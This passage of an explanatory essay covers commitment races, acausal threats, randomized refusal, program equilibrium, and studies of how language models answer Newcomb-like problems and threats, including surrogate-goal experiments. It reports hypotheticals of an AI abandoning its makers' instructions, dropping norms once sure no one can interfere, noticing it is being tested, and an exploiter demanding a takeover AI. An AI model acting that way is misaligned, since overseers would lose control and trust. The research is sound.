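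Bostrom imagines, as a limiting case, a superintelligence so closely aligned with the host that it would shut itself down if it concluded that the host preferred it not to exist. That distinction may not comfort its makers, who would see it abandon their instructions because of its beliefs about beings they had never met, just as they would if an attacker had fooled it. Bostrom thinks some humility about our own instructions may be appropriate, since the host's members would know far more than we do.

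He also notes that some self-interested reasons for following cosmic norms may depend on ignorance. People who don't yet know their place in society have a selfish reason to want fair rules, and may lose it once they find out. Similarly, a young AI might respect the host's norms because it can't rule out that the host controls its surroundings, then stop once it has learned enough to be sure that no one can interfere with it.

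## Commitment races and the cost of thinking further

Knowing more can leave an agent worse off by its own standards, as in a version of Newcomb's problem called Agent Simulates Predictor. The boxes hold the usual amounts, but the player has far more computing power than the predictor, enough to run its whole calculation before she chooses. Suppose she does this and learns the prediction. If the predictor predicts that she will take one box, she can get $1,001,000 by taking both or $1,000,000 by taking one. If it predicts that she will take both, she can get $1,000 by taking both or nothing by taking one. Taking both is better by $1,000 in either case, so she takes both.

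The predictor can't follow all of the stronger player's reasoning, but it can see in outline that she will work out the forecast, treat it as settled and take both boxes. It therefore leaves the opaque box empty, and she gets $1,000. A weaker player who can't work out the forecast can reason only from the link between her choice and the forecast. If she follows UDT, she takes one box and gets $1,000,000. The stronger player ends up with $999,000 less because her extra computing power let her work out the forecast.

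The 2015 post *agents that can predict their newcomb predictor* describes a formal model by Vladimir Slepnev in which both sides search for mathematical proofs. The player looks for a proof that some action earns $1,001,000, then for a proof that one earns $1,000,000, and so on down, and she acts on the first proof she finds. Her search has no time limit, but she can use only the axioms of Peano arithmetic, the standard theory of whole numbers. The predictor can check only proofs up to a certain length, but it uses the stronger axioms of set theory. Since the predictor's search is finite, the player can trace it and prove whether the box is full. If it is full, she proves that taking both boxes earns $1,001,000, and if it is empty, she proves that taking both earns $1,000. She takes both in either case, so the predictor proves that she will and leaves the box empty.

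The post also reverses the roles, giving the player the short search and the stronger axioms. She can no longer trace the predictor's calculation, but she can use set theory to prove that arithmetic never proves anything false. This lets her prove that the predictor will expect one box exactly when she takes one, so she takes one box and earns $1,000,000.

The reversal changes her axioms as well as her computing power. A commenter noted that the losing player can't prove that the predictor's axioms are consistent, so she may be right not to trust its forecast. But stronger axioms alone wouldn't win her the million. Any player who searches in this order and can trace the predictor's calculation takes both boxes whenever the opaque box is full, so an infallible predictor never fills it. An ideal follower of FDT takes one box even when she can see the million. Nobody has a satisfactory general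 method for building that behaviour into a player who acts on whatever she can prove.

A blackmailer can exploit this weakness by being simple. Suppose someone writes a few lines of code that demand money from everyone, regardless of how they would respond. A victim who can read the code takes the demand as fixed and pays. The programmer only needed to know that such victims pay.

### Throwing out the steering wheel

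If an agent gains by settling its choice before others work out theirs, everyone has a reason to hurry. In *The "Commitment Races" problem* (2019), Daniel Kokotajlo argues that AIs could race to commit themselves before they have thought enough to avoid disaster. He is describing agents that judge acts only by their expected consequences and ignore how the situation arose. He calls them bullies because they threaten anyone who seems likely to give in without retaliating, and cowards because they give in to credible threats themselves unless they have a reputation to protect.

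His main example is Chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the one who swerves loses. He gives no payoffs, but suppose they are as follows, with Ann's first:

| | Ben swerves | Ben drives on |
|---|---|---|
| Ann swerves | $0, $0 | −$10, $10 |
| Ann drives on | $10, −$10 | −$1,000, −$1,000 |

If neither driver has committed, Ann should drive on only if she is more than 99 percent sure that Ben will swerve. But if she throws her steering wheel out of the window and Ben sees it, he will swerve, because losing $10 is better than losing $1,000. If he throws his out first and she sees it, she will swerve, so being first is worth $20 to her.

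Ann may have to decide without knowing whether Ben still has his wheel. Let *c* be the chance that he has already thrown it out, and suppose that two drivers who keep their wheels both swerve. She does better by throwing hers out when

10 × (1 − *c*) − 1,000 × *c* > −10 × *c*

which simplifies to *c* < 1 percent. If each driver thinks it very unlikely that the other has already committed, both commit and both lose $1,000.

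Ann could study Ben for another minute before deciding. If she sees that he has no wheel, she will swerve, which avoids a crash but loses her $10. So if Ben knows that she is the sort of driver who looks, he can profit by throwing his wheel out, which commits him to driving straight.

Even a commitment to resist bullying can lead to conflict. Kokotajlo imagines two AIs that each rewrite themselves to punish bullies, but one defines a reasonable demand by the Nash bargaining solution and the other by the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. The Nash solution maximizes the product of the two sides' gains, while Kalai–Smorodinsky gives each side the same fraction of the most it could have gained. Suppose they have $100 to share, but one of them can use at most $50. The Nash solution gives each AI $50, while Kalai–Smorodinsky gives $66.67 to the AI that can use the whole $100 and $33.33 to the other.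 If each AI has adopted the definition that favours it, their demands add up to $116.67. Each then regards the other as a bully, and they go to war when they meet years later.

Kokotajlo argues that the pressure to commit early pushes AIs to do so before they are clever enough to foresee this problem. They would all be better off if they all kept learning, but each can gain by being the first to stop and commit. AIs can also bind themselves more firmly than people can, since they can alter their own code. By contrast, a friend of Kokotajlo's used to tell her parents, as a toddler, that she would hold her breath until they gave her candy, but she had no way to make herself do it.

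One commenter doubted that any of this matters much between superintelligences. The commenter argued that the severity of the threatened harm limits how much a threat can influence its victim, and that an agent strong enough to do great harm can usually take what it wants without bargaining. The commenter made an exception for dealings between universes, where force is useless, but doubted that such dealings occur.

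### Earlier in logical time

Logical time, not clock time, determines who wins a commitment race. One conclusion comes before another in logical time if the reasoning behind the second depends on the first. If Ann decides what to do by working out what Ben will do, his decision comes before hers, even if he makes it a thousand years later. Similarly, someone who works out what a future AI will demand, and obeys, has let the AI commit first. An agent that ignores everyone else and is easy to predict comes very early in logical time. Yudkowsky is suspicious of this whole picture partly because it can make the agent with less computing power the winner.

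A blindfold might protect Ann from Ben's commitment. A commenter on *The Commitment Races problem* suggested this, and argued that agents in separate universes can do something similar by not simulating each other. Kokotajlo replied that others can still see the person wearing the blindfold. If Ann lets them see that she will act only on her prior beliefs, she has made a commitment of her own. Two blindfolded drivers can still crash if each expects the other to swerve.

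*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) originally claimed that an artificial superintelligence could easily resist acausal influence by not simulating anyone until it had committed. Within days, its author found a potentially fatal flaw. The paper now claims only that the proposed solution might stop a small overlap between two sides' demands from escalating into disaster.

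UDT seems to offer a better escape. An agent that learns of a demand late can still do what it would have committed to do earlier, so it needn't commit while it still knows little. This idea is fairly clear when God asks for $5 after His coin has landed heads, because the agent once didn't know how the coin would land. But suppose God makes the same offer using a distant digit of pi, and asks for $5 because the digit is odd. An agent that hasn't calculated the digit gives even odds that it is odd, so it values the policy of paying as highly as it would before a coin flip. An agent that has calculated the digit values the same policy at −$5.

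The digit was always odd, so the agent can't choose a valuation by asking what was still undetermined. It has to choose which stage of its own ignorance to reason from. An agent discovers logical facts gradually, in an order that depends on how its makers built it and what it happened to think about. If it goes back far enough to forget the digit, it may also lose reasoning it needs to choose a good policy.

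An agent facing a threat might ask what it would have committed to before it learned that this threatener exists. If it keeps its general knowledge that such threateners are common and stubborn, it may conclude that it would have committed to giving in. If it sets that knowledge aside too, it may find that it would have committed to something foolish. Kokotajlo said that every method he had heard of for constructing this hypothetical failed in one of these ways.

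Schwarz has suggested that an FDT agent could avoid imagining a mathematical falsehood about its own choice by supposing only that it is the kind of agent that refuses. This supposition isn't contradictory, because some possible agents are of that kind. It may help the agent compare its options, but it doesn't determine how much arithmetic the agent should forget.

Conditional commitments have a similar difficulty. An agent might commit to retaliate "unless I meet someone with a good reason for acting this way", and fill in the details later. But to work out which exceptions to allow, it has to think about the agents it might meet. It may discover one that will threaten it whatever it does, and give in by making an exception for that agent.

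An agent therefore has to decide, while it still knows very little, how long to think before it commits. It can't safely choose to think as little as possible. Wei Dai recalled the point, from a 2009 discussion, that if your opponents reason as you do, they will also decide to think less. Two similar agents might escape the race this way, since each could expect the other to match its patience. But he thought it would be very hard to use such reasoning to set an AI's initial thinking time.

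### Refusing some of the time

Yudkowsky's main defence is to make unfair demands unprofitable without refusing them every time. Suppose two players have $10 to divide and you think a fair share is $5 each. The other player demands $6 and will leave you both with nothing if you don't agree. You accept with a probability slightly below 5/6. The other player then gets, on average, slightly less than

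5/6 × $6 = $5

so demanding $6 is no better than asking for a fair share. For any demand *d* above $5, you accept with a probability slightly below 5/*d*.

| Demand | Chance of accepting, just under | Demander's average | Your average |
|---|---|---|---|
| $6 | 83.3% | $5 | $3.33 |
| $7 | 71.4% | $5 | $2.14 |
| $8 | 62.5% | $5 | $1.25 |
| $9 | 55.6% | $5 | $0.56 |

Committing to the demand earlier doesn't help the other player, because your chance of accepting depends only on the demand's size. But if you meet a player who demands $6 regardless, the policy earns you an average of $3.33, when you could have had $4 by always accepting.

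The method also applies to blackmail, where the blackmailer's fair share is nothing. If the blackmailer gains *G* when the victim pays and loses *L* when the victim refuses, blackmail is unprofitable as long as the victim's chance of paying is less than *L* / (*G* + *L*). In Mechanical Blackmail, the victim can therefore pay 99.9 percent of the time and still keep the threat unprofitable. Against a blackmailer who threatens everybody, this policy costs the victim about $2,000 on average, while always refusing costs $1,000,000. But if the blackmailer loses nothing when the victim refuses, *L* is zero, and the victim must never pay.

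All this assumes that the threatener can't foresee the outcome of the victim's random choice. A blackmailer who simulates her perfectly, including the source of her randomness, will threaten her only when she is going to pay, which is nearly always. In the $10 game, a player with the same ability would demand $6 whenever you were going to accept it and $5 otherwise, for an average of about $5.83. So randomized refusal works best against opponents who know your policy but can't predict your random choices. Against the near-perfect predictors in many acausal threats, you need a source of randomness that they can't copy, or you have to refuse every time.

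It also assumes that the two sides roughly agree about fairness. If each believes it deserves $6 of the $10, each thinks the other's fair share is $4. When one of them asks for $6, the other accepts with a probability slightly below 4/6, so they end up with nothing at least a third of the time, although neither is trying to exploit the other.

Yudkowsky had considered honest disagreement in an earlier post, *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation*. In his example, two programs play four rounds of the prisoner's dilemma. In each round, they get 3 points each if both cooperate and 2 each if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. Mutual cooperation throughout earns each program 12 points, and mutual defection throughout earns each 8. Suppose one program offers to cooperate in three rounds and defect in the fourth, provided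 that the other always cooperates. It would get 14 points and the other would get 9. Since 9 is better than 8, a program that accepts any improvement on mutual defection will agree, and opponents who can read its code will never offer it anything better.

Yudkowsky's rule is to accept less than your fair share only if the other side also ends up with less than what you consider its fair share. For example, you could accept 10 points for yourself and 11 for an opponent with a different idea of fairness. The opponent does better than the 8 it would get from mutual defection, but worse than the 12 it would get under your idea of fairness, so it gains nothing from its own. The opponent's alternatives also matter, because a slight loss on each deal won't discourage it if it can get the same unfair deal from several other players.

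Stuart Armstrong proposed in the comments that each player should get the share the other thinks is fair for it. If both think they deserve $6 of the $10, each gets $4 and they lose only $2 between them. Critics objected that this lets a player reduce the other's share without reducing its own, so a player could do this out of spite or threaten to do it.

Yudkowsky's post takes the definition of a fair outcome for granted, calling it "magical". *Cooperative Oracles* formalizes and generalizes his idea by giving each player its own set of outcomes in which it doesn't feel exploited. The players then don't need a shared definition of fairness, but their sets may not overlap.

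### Programs that read each other's code

Agents that can read each other's code might avoid the race by making their choices depend on each other. In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014) study programs that do this in a single round of the game. The simplest, a "fair" program, cooperates if and only if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it.

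Two fair programs seem likely to get stuck, each waiting for proof about the other. They avoid this through Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic. It states that if a system can prove "if this statement is provable, then it is true", the system can prove the statement itself. Take the statement "both programs cooperate":

1. If the statement is provable, each program will find a proof that the other cooperates.
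2. Each program will then cooperate, so the statement will be true.
3. The system can prove these two steps, so by Löb's theorem it can prove that both programs cooperate.
4. Each program finds the proof and cooperates.

Neither program has to commit first or simulate the other simulating it, and their code doesn't have to match. Such a program never cooperates with an opponent that defects. The agreement is hard to picture as a train of thought. *Inside the mind of a fair player cooperating* describes how its author could follow the original proof but couldn't imagine being a player who reasoned that way, and later found a more explicit proof by defining fairness differently.

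A fair program also cooperates with one that always cooperates, although it could safely defect. Barasz and colleagues describe a "prudent" program that exploits such opponents while still cooperating with programs like itself, so cooperating unconditionally is risky even when programs are transparent to each other.

These results show that rational agents who understand each other needn't betray each other, which was Yudkowsky's original reason for developing timeless decision theory. They don't settle which agreement the agents will reach. The prisoner's dilemma has an obvious fair outcome because both players are in the same position, but most bargains are less symmetrical. Anthony DiGiovanni, who works on bargaining between AIs, pointed out that even in the prisoner's dilemma, a program could use a biased coin to insist on a deal that leaves its opponent only slightly better off than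 mutual defection. An opponent that reads the program's code would then face a fixed demand again.

The agents also have to choose their programs before they can read each other's. If they pick programs that accept only incompatible outcomes, they will fail to agree, even though both can then see exactly why.

### Doubts about updatelessness

The argument for choosing policies instead of single acts looks very strong. Soares and Fallenstein point out that an agent choosing among policies can always pick the policy of responding to each observation as it comes. An agent that only responds to observations can't always imitate a policy chooser. So the policy chooser should never do worse, judged by its starting beliefs.

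Martín Soto's criticism concerns those starting beliefs. Suppose Ann initially thinks there is only a 0.1 percent chance that Ben will commit. She expects a policy of driving on no matter what she sees to earn her about $9, so she adopts it. She then sees Ben's steering wheel on the road. Someone who updated on this would swerve, but Ann follows the policy that looked best beforehand and loses $1,000. Her theory gives her no reason to think she made a mistake. Two updateless agents who start out wrong about each other can both foresee the crash when they meet and still drive into it.

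Soto also doubts that randomized refusal escapes the race. Another player could commit to giving nothing to anyone who treats $5 as the fair share, and to leaving $4 for anyone who accepts that $6 is fair. If you adapt to this commitment, you will change your idea of fairness. Yudkowsky replied that sufficiently smart agents will choose policies that don't reward an opponent for trying to be more sophisticated. Soto accepted that superintelligences could all do this, but asked why they would be likely to. The wish not to reward such manoeuvres is an idea about fairness, and others might not share it. A young superintelligence that thinks most others are simulating it and adapting to its choices has a reason to be stubborn instead.

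DiGiovanni also argues that an agent that never gives in to threats can still be harmed. It can't be exploited, but that is almost true by definition. Threateners may commit to their threats for the same reason that refusers commit to refusing, to avoid losing bargaining power. A threatener that carries out its threat against a refuser isn't necessarily stupid, because the commitment may have looked good when it was made. But he expects such commitments to be rare, since they probably require an agent with unusual values and little to lose.

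He also argues that an AI could be excellent at solving problems it faces alone, or at getting a group to cooperate, without being good at commitment races. He would leave the choice of bargaining strategy to smarter AIs and focus on safeguards that make failed bargains less harmful, such as surrogate goals.

Wei Dai wrote in *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever* (2023) that he was unsure whether UDT was even on the right track. One problem he lists is that commitment races extend into logical time, where nobody knows how to make the obvious form of updatelessness work. Another is that UDT assumes an agent has no special concern for itself, although humans seem to have one.

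He also describes a population in which most agents follow UDT or its relatives, a few follow CDT, and nobody can tell which are which. Random pairs play one round of the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose 10 percent follow CDT, and the payoffs are 2 each for mutual cooperation, 1 each for mutual defection, and 3 for defecting against a cooperator, who gets 0. The UDT agents cooperate, because they usually meet each other, and average 1.8. The CDT agents defect and average 2.8. Cooperating is right by the UDT agents' own theory, since they would get only 1 if they all defected, but the CDT agents still do better.

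In the discussion of Kokotajlo's post, Wei Dai said that he had worked on commitment races on and off since 2009 without much progress, and that others had got stuck in roughly the same place. Yudkowsky had explained what he would do in one game, but Wei Dai didn't know how to turn that into a general theory. He thought it plausible that the solution is for everyone to race as cleverly as they can.

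Kokotajlo is more hopeful. He observes that most people would probably pay to free a kidnapped relative, yet kidnapping for ransom is uncommon because governments suppress it. He expects AIs to build institutions that are at least as effective. Wei Dai answered that humans handle threats badly, giving in even to threats of hell, and that AIs trained to learn from humans might do no better. Acausal threats could also be worse than human ones. A human tyrant has to keep his victims alive and working, but a distant exploiter could demand that its victims build an AI that shares its goals and let that AI take over.

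### Whether an early refusal is intelligent

Kokotajlo remarks that a rock can't be exploited. It comes earlier in logical time than almost anything else, and nobody gains by threatening it. An agent that commits to refusing every threat before thinking about anyone else gets much of the same protection for similar reasons. Under the three-band claim, refusing threats takes strong reasoning, but a very simple program can also refuse, and its refusal is easier for opponents to predict.

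The simple program has difficulty recognizing what to refuse. It may mistake a fair request for a threat, like the AIs with rival bargaining solutions, or miss a threat in an unfamiliar form. Kokotajlo suggests giving an AI something like a classifier that detects exploitation and a process for revising it. The AI could also keep thinking but avoid detailed thought about what particular opponents will demand until it has found a good way of bargaining. This is a milder version of the epistemic exclusion that Yudkowsky recommended for distant superintelligences. It takes intelligence, but the AI must also know which thoughts to postpone before it has had them.

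Humans have commitments of this kind that they never chose. Kokotajlo suggests that the anger that drives someone to avenge a murdered family is arguably a commitment that person made by being born. Evolution and culture tested such dispositions over many generations, so the dispositions can reflect knowledge that the people who have them lack. A new AI's first guess at a policy has not been tested this way. Kokotajlo once resolved to be updateless from then on, and is now glad that he had no way to bind himself.

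The philosopher Derek Parfit examined the value of such dispositions in 1984. He imagined two people on an island, one of whom has a bomb that could kill them both and has visibly become someone who always carries out his threats. He uses this to enslave the other. The slave then makes himself someone who always ignores threats, and lets the master see it. Threatening him is now pointless, so he is free. But one day the master forgets this and threatens to explode the bomb unless he gets a coconut. The former slave refuses, and both die. Parfit thought it was rational to acquire the disposition but irrational to act on it.

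Parfit also noted that the master had been foolish not to announce in advance that he would ignore any such change in his slave. If the master had committed to this first, the slave's becoming a threat-ignorer would have killed them both. A slave who knew about that commitment would have had a reason to stay a slave, while one who became a threat-ignorer without checking would have been gambling that the master hadn't thought of it.

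## How language models respond to threats and prediction problems

Parfit's slave chose to become someone who ignores threats, but a language model gets its dispositions from training, and its developers may not know what those dispositions are. Since 2024, researchers have tried to find out by giving models written prediction problems and comparing the answers of weaker and stronger models. They have learned more about which decision theory the answers fit than about whether the models give in to threats.

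### Questions about predictors and copies

In 2024 the decision theorist Caspar Oesterheld and several colleagues published a set of multiple-choice questions about Newcomb-like problems, where an agent's choice is evidence about what its copies will do or what a predictor has forecast. The current version is called DTBench. According to the research institute Epoch AI, it has 537 handcrafted questions, most of them written by Oesterheld, and a second expert checked every answer. Of these questions, 407 have a correct answer, such as those that ask what causal decision theory (CDT) would recommend. The other 130 ask for the model's own view, such as whether to take one box or two.

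The 2024 study found that models with a better understanding of the theories were also more likely to favor EDT where it differs from CDT. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5, then the company's most capable model, reports the same pattern among recent Claude models. Anthropic also varied how much each model reasoned before answering. With more reasoning, the models understood the theories better and agreed with EDT more often. Differences in training can't explain that result, because each model had the same training at every setting.

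Among models tested on the dataset that understood a particular scenario equally well, the generally more capable ones still leaned further towards EDT in that scenario. This suggests that stronger models don't favour EDT only because they are better at working out what it recommends.

*Lielo valodas modeļu lēmumu teorētiskā uzvedība Ņūkomba tipa problēmās*, a University of Latvia thesis on the same subject, collected 5,760 answers and found 84 percent support for EDT on average. But the models it tested scored 93.8 percent on questions about EDT and only 48.7 percent on questions about CDT, so some of them may have rejected CDT without understanding it. That can't explain the answers of the strongest models. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5 answers 98 percent of DTBench's capability questions correctly, compared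 with 40 percent for random guessing. Scores this high leave the test little room to measure further improvement.

### Whether the models lean towards EDT or FDT

A real shift towards EDT would count against the three-band claim. In Mechanical Blackmail, followers of EDT and CDT both pay, and only followers of FDT refuse. A score that measures agreement with EDT against CDT therefore can't show whether a model would pay. EDT and FDT also give the same answer on most DTBench questions, so a model moving towards FDT would seem to be moving towards EDT.

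Anthropic looked for signs of FDT in Mythos 5's written reasoning. In 102 transcripts, the model worked out what FDT or a related theory would recommend, and in 100 of them it chose what it thought FDT recommends. It concluded that FDT agreed with EDT in 90 transcripts, and always chose the answer they shared. In the other 12, it concluded that FDT agreed with CDT against EDT, and it chose FDT's answer in 10. Anthropic thinks a trend towards FDT may describe the models better, but it had no expert labels to check whether Mythos 5 was right about what FDT recommends.

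In one of these transcripts, the stock-trading AI receives a message about a possible scandal. Mythos 5 reasons that paying $100 million can't affect whether there is a scandal, and refuses. It also names the paper the problem comes from and notes which answer is expected. Anthropic acknowledges that the model's choice may partly reflect its awareness of being tested. Even if it doesn't, we can't infer from the refusal what Mythos 5 would do in Mechanical Blackmail, because followers of CDT also refuse in this case.

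The evidence from an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.7, is less favourable to FDT. Emery Cooper, the expert who checked DTBench's answers, looked at 17 questions on which the model didn't fully agree with EDT. She thought EDT and FDT gave the same answer on 13 of them, so the model was departing from both theories there. Only 2 clearly separated an agent that chooses policies in advance, as UDT recommends, from an ordinary follower of EDT. She had left out another 16 questions that partly measure something else, such as whether an AI assistant must warn a programmer that her training method favours CDT.

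### What training contributes

Capability is also hard to separate from how and when a company trained its models. The correlation between understanding decision theory and rejecting CDT's answers is 0.97 across Anthropic's models, compared with about 0.55 across OpenAI's. Among Anthropic's flagship models, release date predicts rejection of CDT as well as understanding does. Some readers guessed that Anthropic trains on more text from LessWrong, where FDT is popular, but nobody outside the company has confirmed this.

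Training can also push a model the other way. In a recent experiment, researchers trained Kimi K2.6, a model from Moonshot AI, on prisoner's dilemmas against copies of itself. Each copy got 1 point if both cooperated and nothing if both defected. If only one defected, it got 2 points and the cooperator lost 1. The researchers sampled 16 answers at a time, scored each by its average payoff against the others, and reinforced those that scored above the group's average.

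Suppose 12 of the 16 answers cooperate and 4 defect. A cooperating answer faces 11 cooperators and 4 defectors, so it averages 7/15, or about 0.47 points. A defecting answer faces 12 cooperators and 3 defectors, so it averages 24/15, or 1.6 points. Training therefore strengthens defection until all the copies defect and get nothing.

The effect spread to abstract questions. After training, Kimi was 3.4 times as likely to say that CDT is the correct theory. On DTBench's questions about the model's own view, 24 answers switched from EDT to CDT and only 2 switched the other way. This supports Casper's argument that reward-based training can teach an agent to take its situation as given. But the researchers designed the exercise to make the effect easy to see, and they don't know how strong it would be in the training that companies actually do. If it is strong, a model trained to compete with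 other agents could become more capable and also easier for a predictor to blackmail.

### Why a stated preference is not a refusal policy

A model's opinion about decision theory may be a poor guide to whether it would give in to a blackmailer who predicts its behaviour. When researchers asked Claude Fable 5 which theory it preferred, it chose functional decision theory (FDT) 100 times out of 100. Yet in a separate informal test, it took both boxes in Newcomb's problem, although FDT recommends taking only one. It switched to one box when the prompt told it to ignore the consensus among philosophers.

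*Every Major LLM Endorses Newcomb One-Boxing*, a 2025 blog post, reports another mismatch. All the leading models recommended taking one box, but early results suggested that they were less willing to cooperate with a copy of themselves in a prisoner's dilemma, which has a similar structure. The post also warns that a model's stated reasons may not be its real ones. A model could have learned the popular answer to a famous puzzle without learning to apply the same reasoning elsewhere.

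An informal test of seven newer models in early 2026 also found that all of them took one box. When the tester replaced the $1,000,000 with $1,001, two of the models, DeepSeek and Kimi, switched to taking both boxes. DeepSeek had assumed a predictor that is right 99 percent of the time. Under EDT, one-boxing is then worth about $991 and two-boxing about $1,010, so switching is correct. Grok made the same calculation but still took one box. A blackmailer could easily misjudge a model that calculates correctly but doesn't act on the result.

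All seven models also answered "one third" to the Sleeping Beauty problem. If they reasoned the same way about a simulation-based threat, a threatener might sway them just by claiming to have made more copies of them. Only a direct test would show whether they do, because a model that answers "one third" to a well-known puzzle might still dismiss a threatener who claims to have copied it a trillion times.

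An unreliable refusal is also a weak deterrent when threats take little effort to make. A blackmailer with access to the model could, like the boxed AI with its gatekeeper, try many wordings on copies of it and then send the one that works most often. None of these tests measures how often a model gives in to the most persuasive wording an opponent can find, which researchers would need to know to measure its protection.

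### Threats against something harmless

DiGiovanni recommended surrogate goals to make failed bargains less harmful. Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, tried to give language models such goals. In their example, an AI agent makes decisions for Bob, and Alice threatens to spend $100 on advertisements attacking his business unless he leaves the local market. Bob therefore makes his agent care as much about preventing Alice from burning $100 of her own money as about preventing the advertisements. She can now threaten to burn the money instead, with the same chance of getting her way. If the agent refuses and she carries out the threat, Bob loses nothing.

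Suppose the advertisements would cost Bob $10,000 and his agent gives in to 30 percent of such threats. If Alice always carries out her threat when the agent refuses, the advertisements cost Bob an average of $7,000 per threat. If she threatens to burn money instead, he loses nothing when she carries out the threat, though his agent still gives in 30 percent of the time.

A surrogate goal leaves Alice no worse off, whereas a refusal policy tries to make her threats unprofitable. Bob also doesn't need to work out whether she will threaten him. But Alice has to believe that the agent really cares about the surrogate outcome as much as the real one, and she has no reason to prefer the harmless threat. Bob could give her one by making the agent slightly less willing to give in to real threats, but this changes how it treats people who ignore the surrogate goal, perhaps for the worse.

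Oesterheld and colleagues tested the idea in 101 scenarios, which GPT-4 drafted and the researchers corrected. In one, a fraudulent company threatens to spend money spreading rumours about a restaurant owner unless he buys a listing in its directory. In the surrogate version, it threatens to burn the same amount of money instead. The model could only give in or refuse, and the researchers sampled 20 answers per scenario to estimate how often it gave in.

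They compared four methods using GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, all of them far behind current models:

1. **Prompting.** The instructions explain surrogate goals and tell the model to adopt one.
2. **Fine-tuning.** Further training teaches the model to respond to surrogate threats as it did to real ones.
3. **Three steps.** The model first checks for a surrogate threat. In a fresh conversation, it rewrites any it finds as the corresponding real threat. In a third conversation, it responds to the rewritten version without knowing about the original.
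4. **Three steps with a trained translator.** This is the same procedure, with extra training for the rewriting step.

The researchers also checked whether the models gave too much weight to money being burned when nobody was threatening anyone, for example when a bush fire might destroy a house with cash inside.

| Method | Match between responses to surrogate and real threats | Typical change in answers when there is no threat |
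|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Much worse than the other methods | Just over 5 percentage points with written reasoning, more than 10 without |
| Fine-tuning | Best | About 9 points |
| Three steps, with or without the trained translator | Close second | At most 1 to 5 points, depending on the model |

The three-step method is the best overall because it rarely affects anything except surrogate threats. Fine-tuning, which the researchers tried only on GPT-3.5, worked better when the model trained on its own earlier answers than on answers from the stronger GPT-4. Greater capability didn't reliably prevent side effects either. Simple prompting made Claude 3 Opus much worse on standard tests, mostly because it refused more questions, but didn't hurt the similarly capable GPT-4. The three-step results for GPT-3.5 are unreliable because the model often refused to rewrite the threats, leaving usable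 answers for only 55 of the 101 scenarios.

The experiments don't measure how often these models would naturally give in, because the researchers changed the instructions to get more varied responses. In early trials, some models seemed never to give in, which would have made the surrogate goal trivial to implement. Even strong models also often gave in to pointless threats as readily as to real ones, so the researchers told the models to ignore pointless threats. They suspect the models gave in because people in the training text rarely make threats without a reason. If someone demands $100 and threatens to bake nine extremely salty loaves otherwise, the victim probably has some reason to want to prevent the baking.

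So neither these results nor the DTBench studies show whether greater intelligence makes a model more or less likely to give in. The threats were also ordinary ones, sent as messages. In principle, a surrogate goal could deflect an acausal threat too, if the threatener could foresee that threatening some harmless waste of computing power would work as well as threatening to torture copies. But the agent would have to recognize a threat that nobody had sent, and the threatener would have to predict the surrogate goal without being told about it.

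Greater intelligence might even make a surrogate goal harder to maintain. Oesterheld and colleagues separated the three conversations partly because a model that knows a threat is harmless may be less inclined to give in. A more capable model might notice that the threat is a translation. If it then refused more often, Alice would have a reason to go back to threatening Bob's business.
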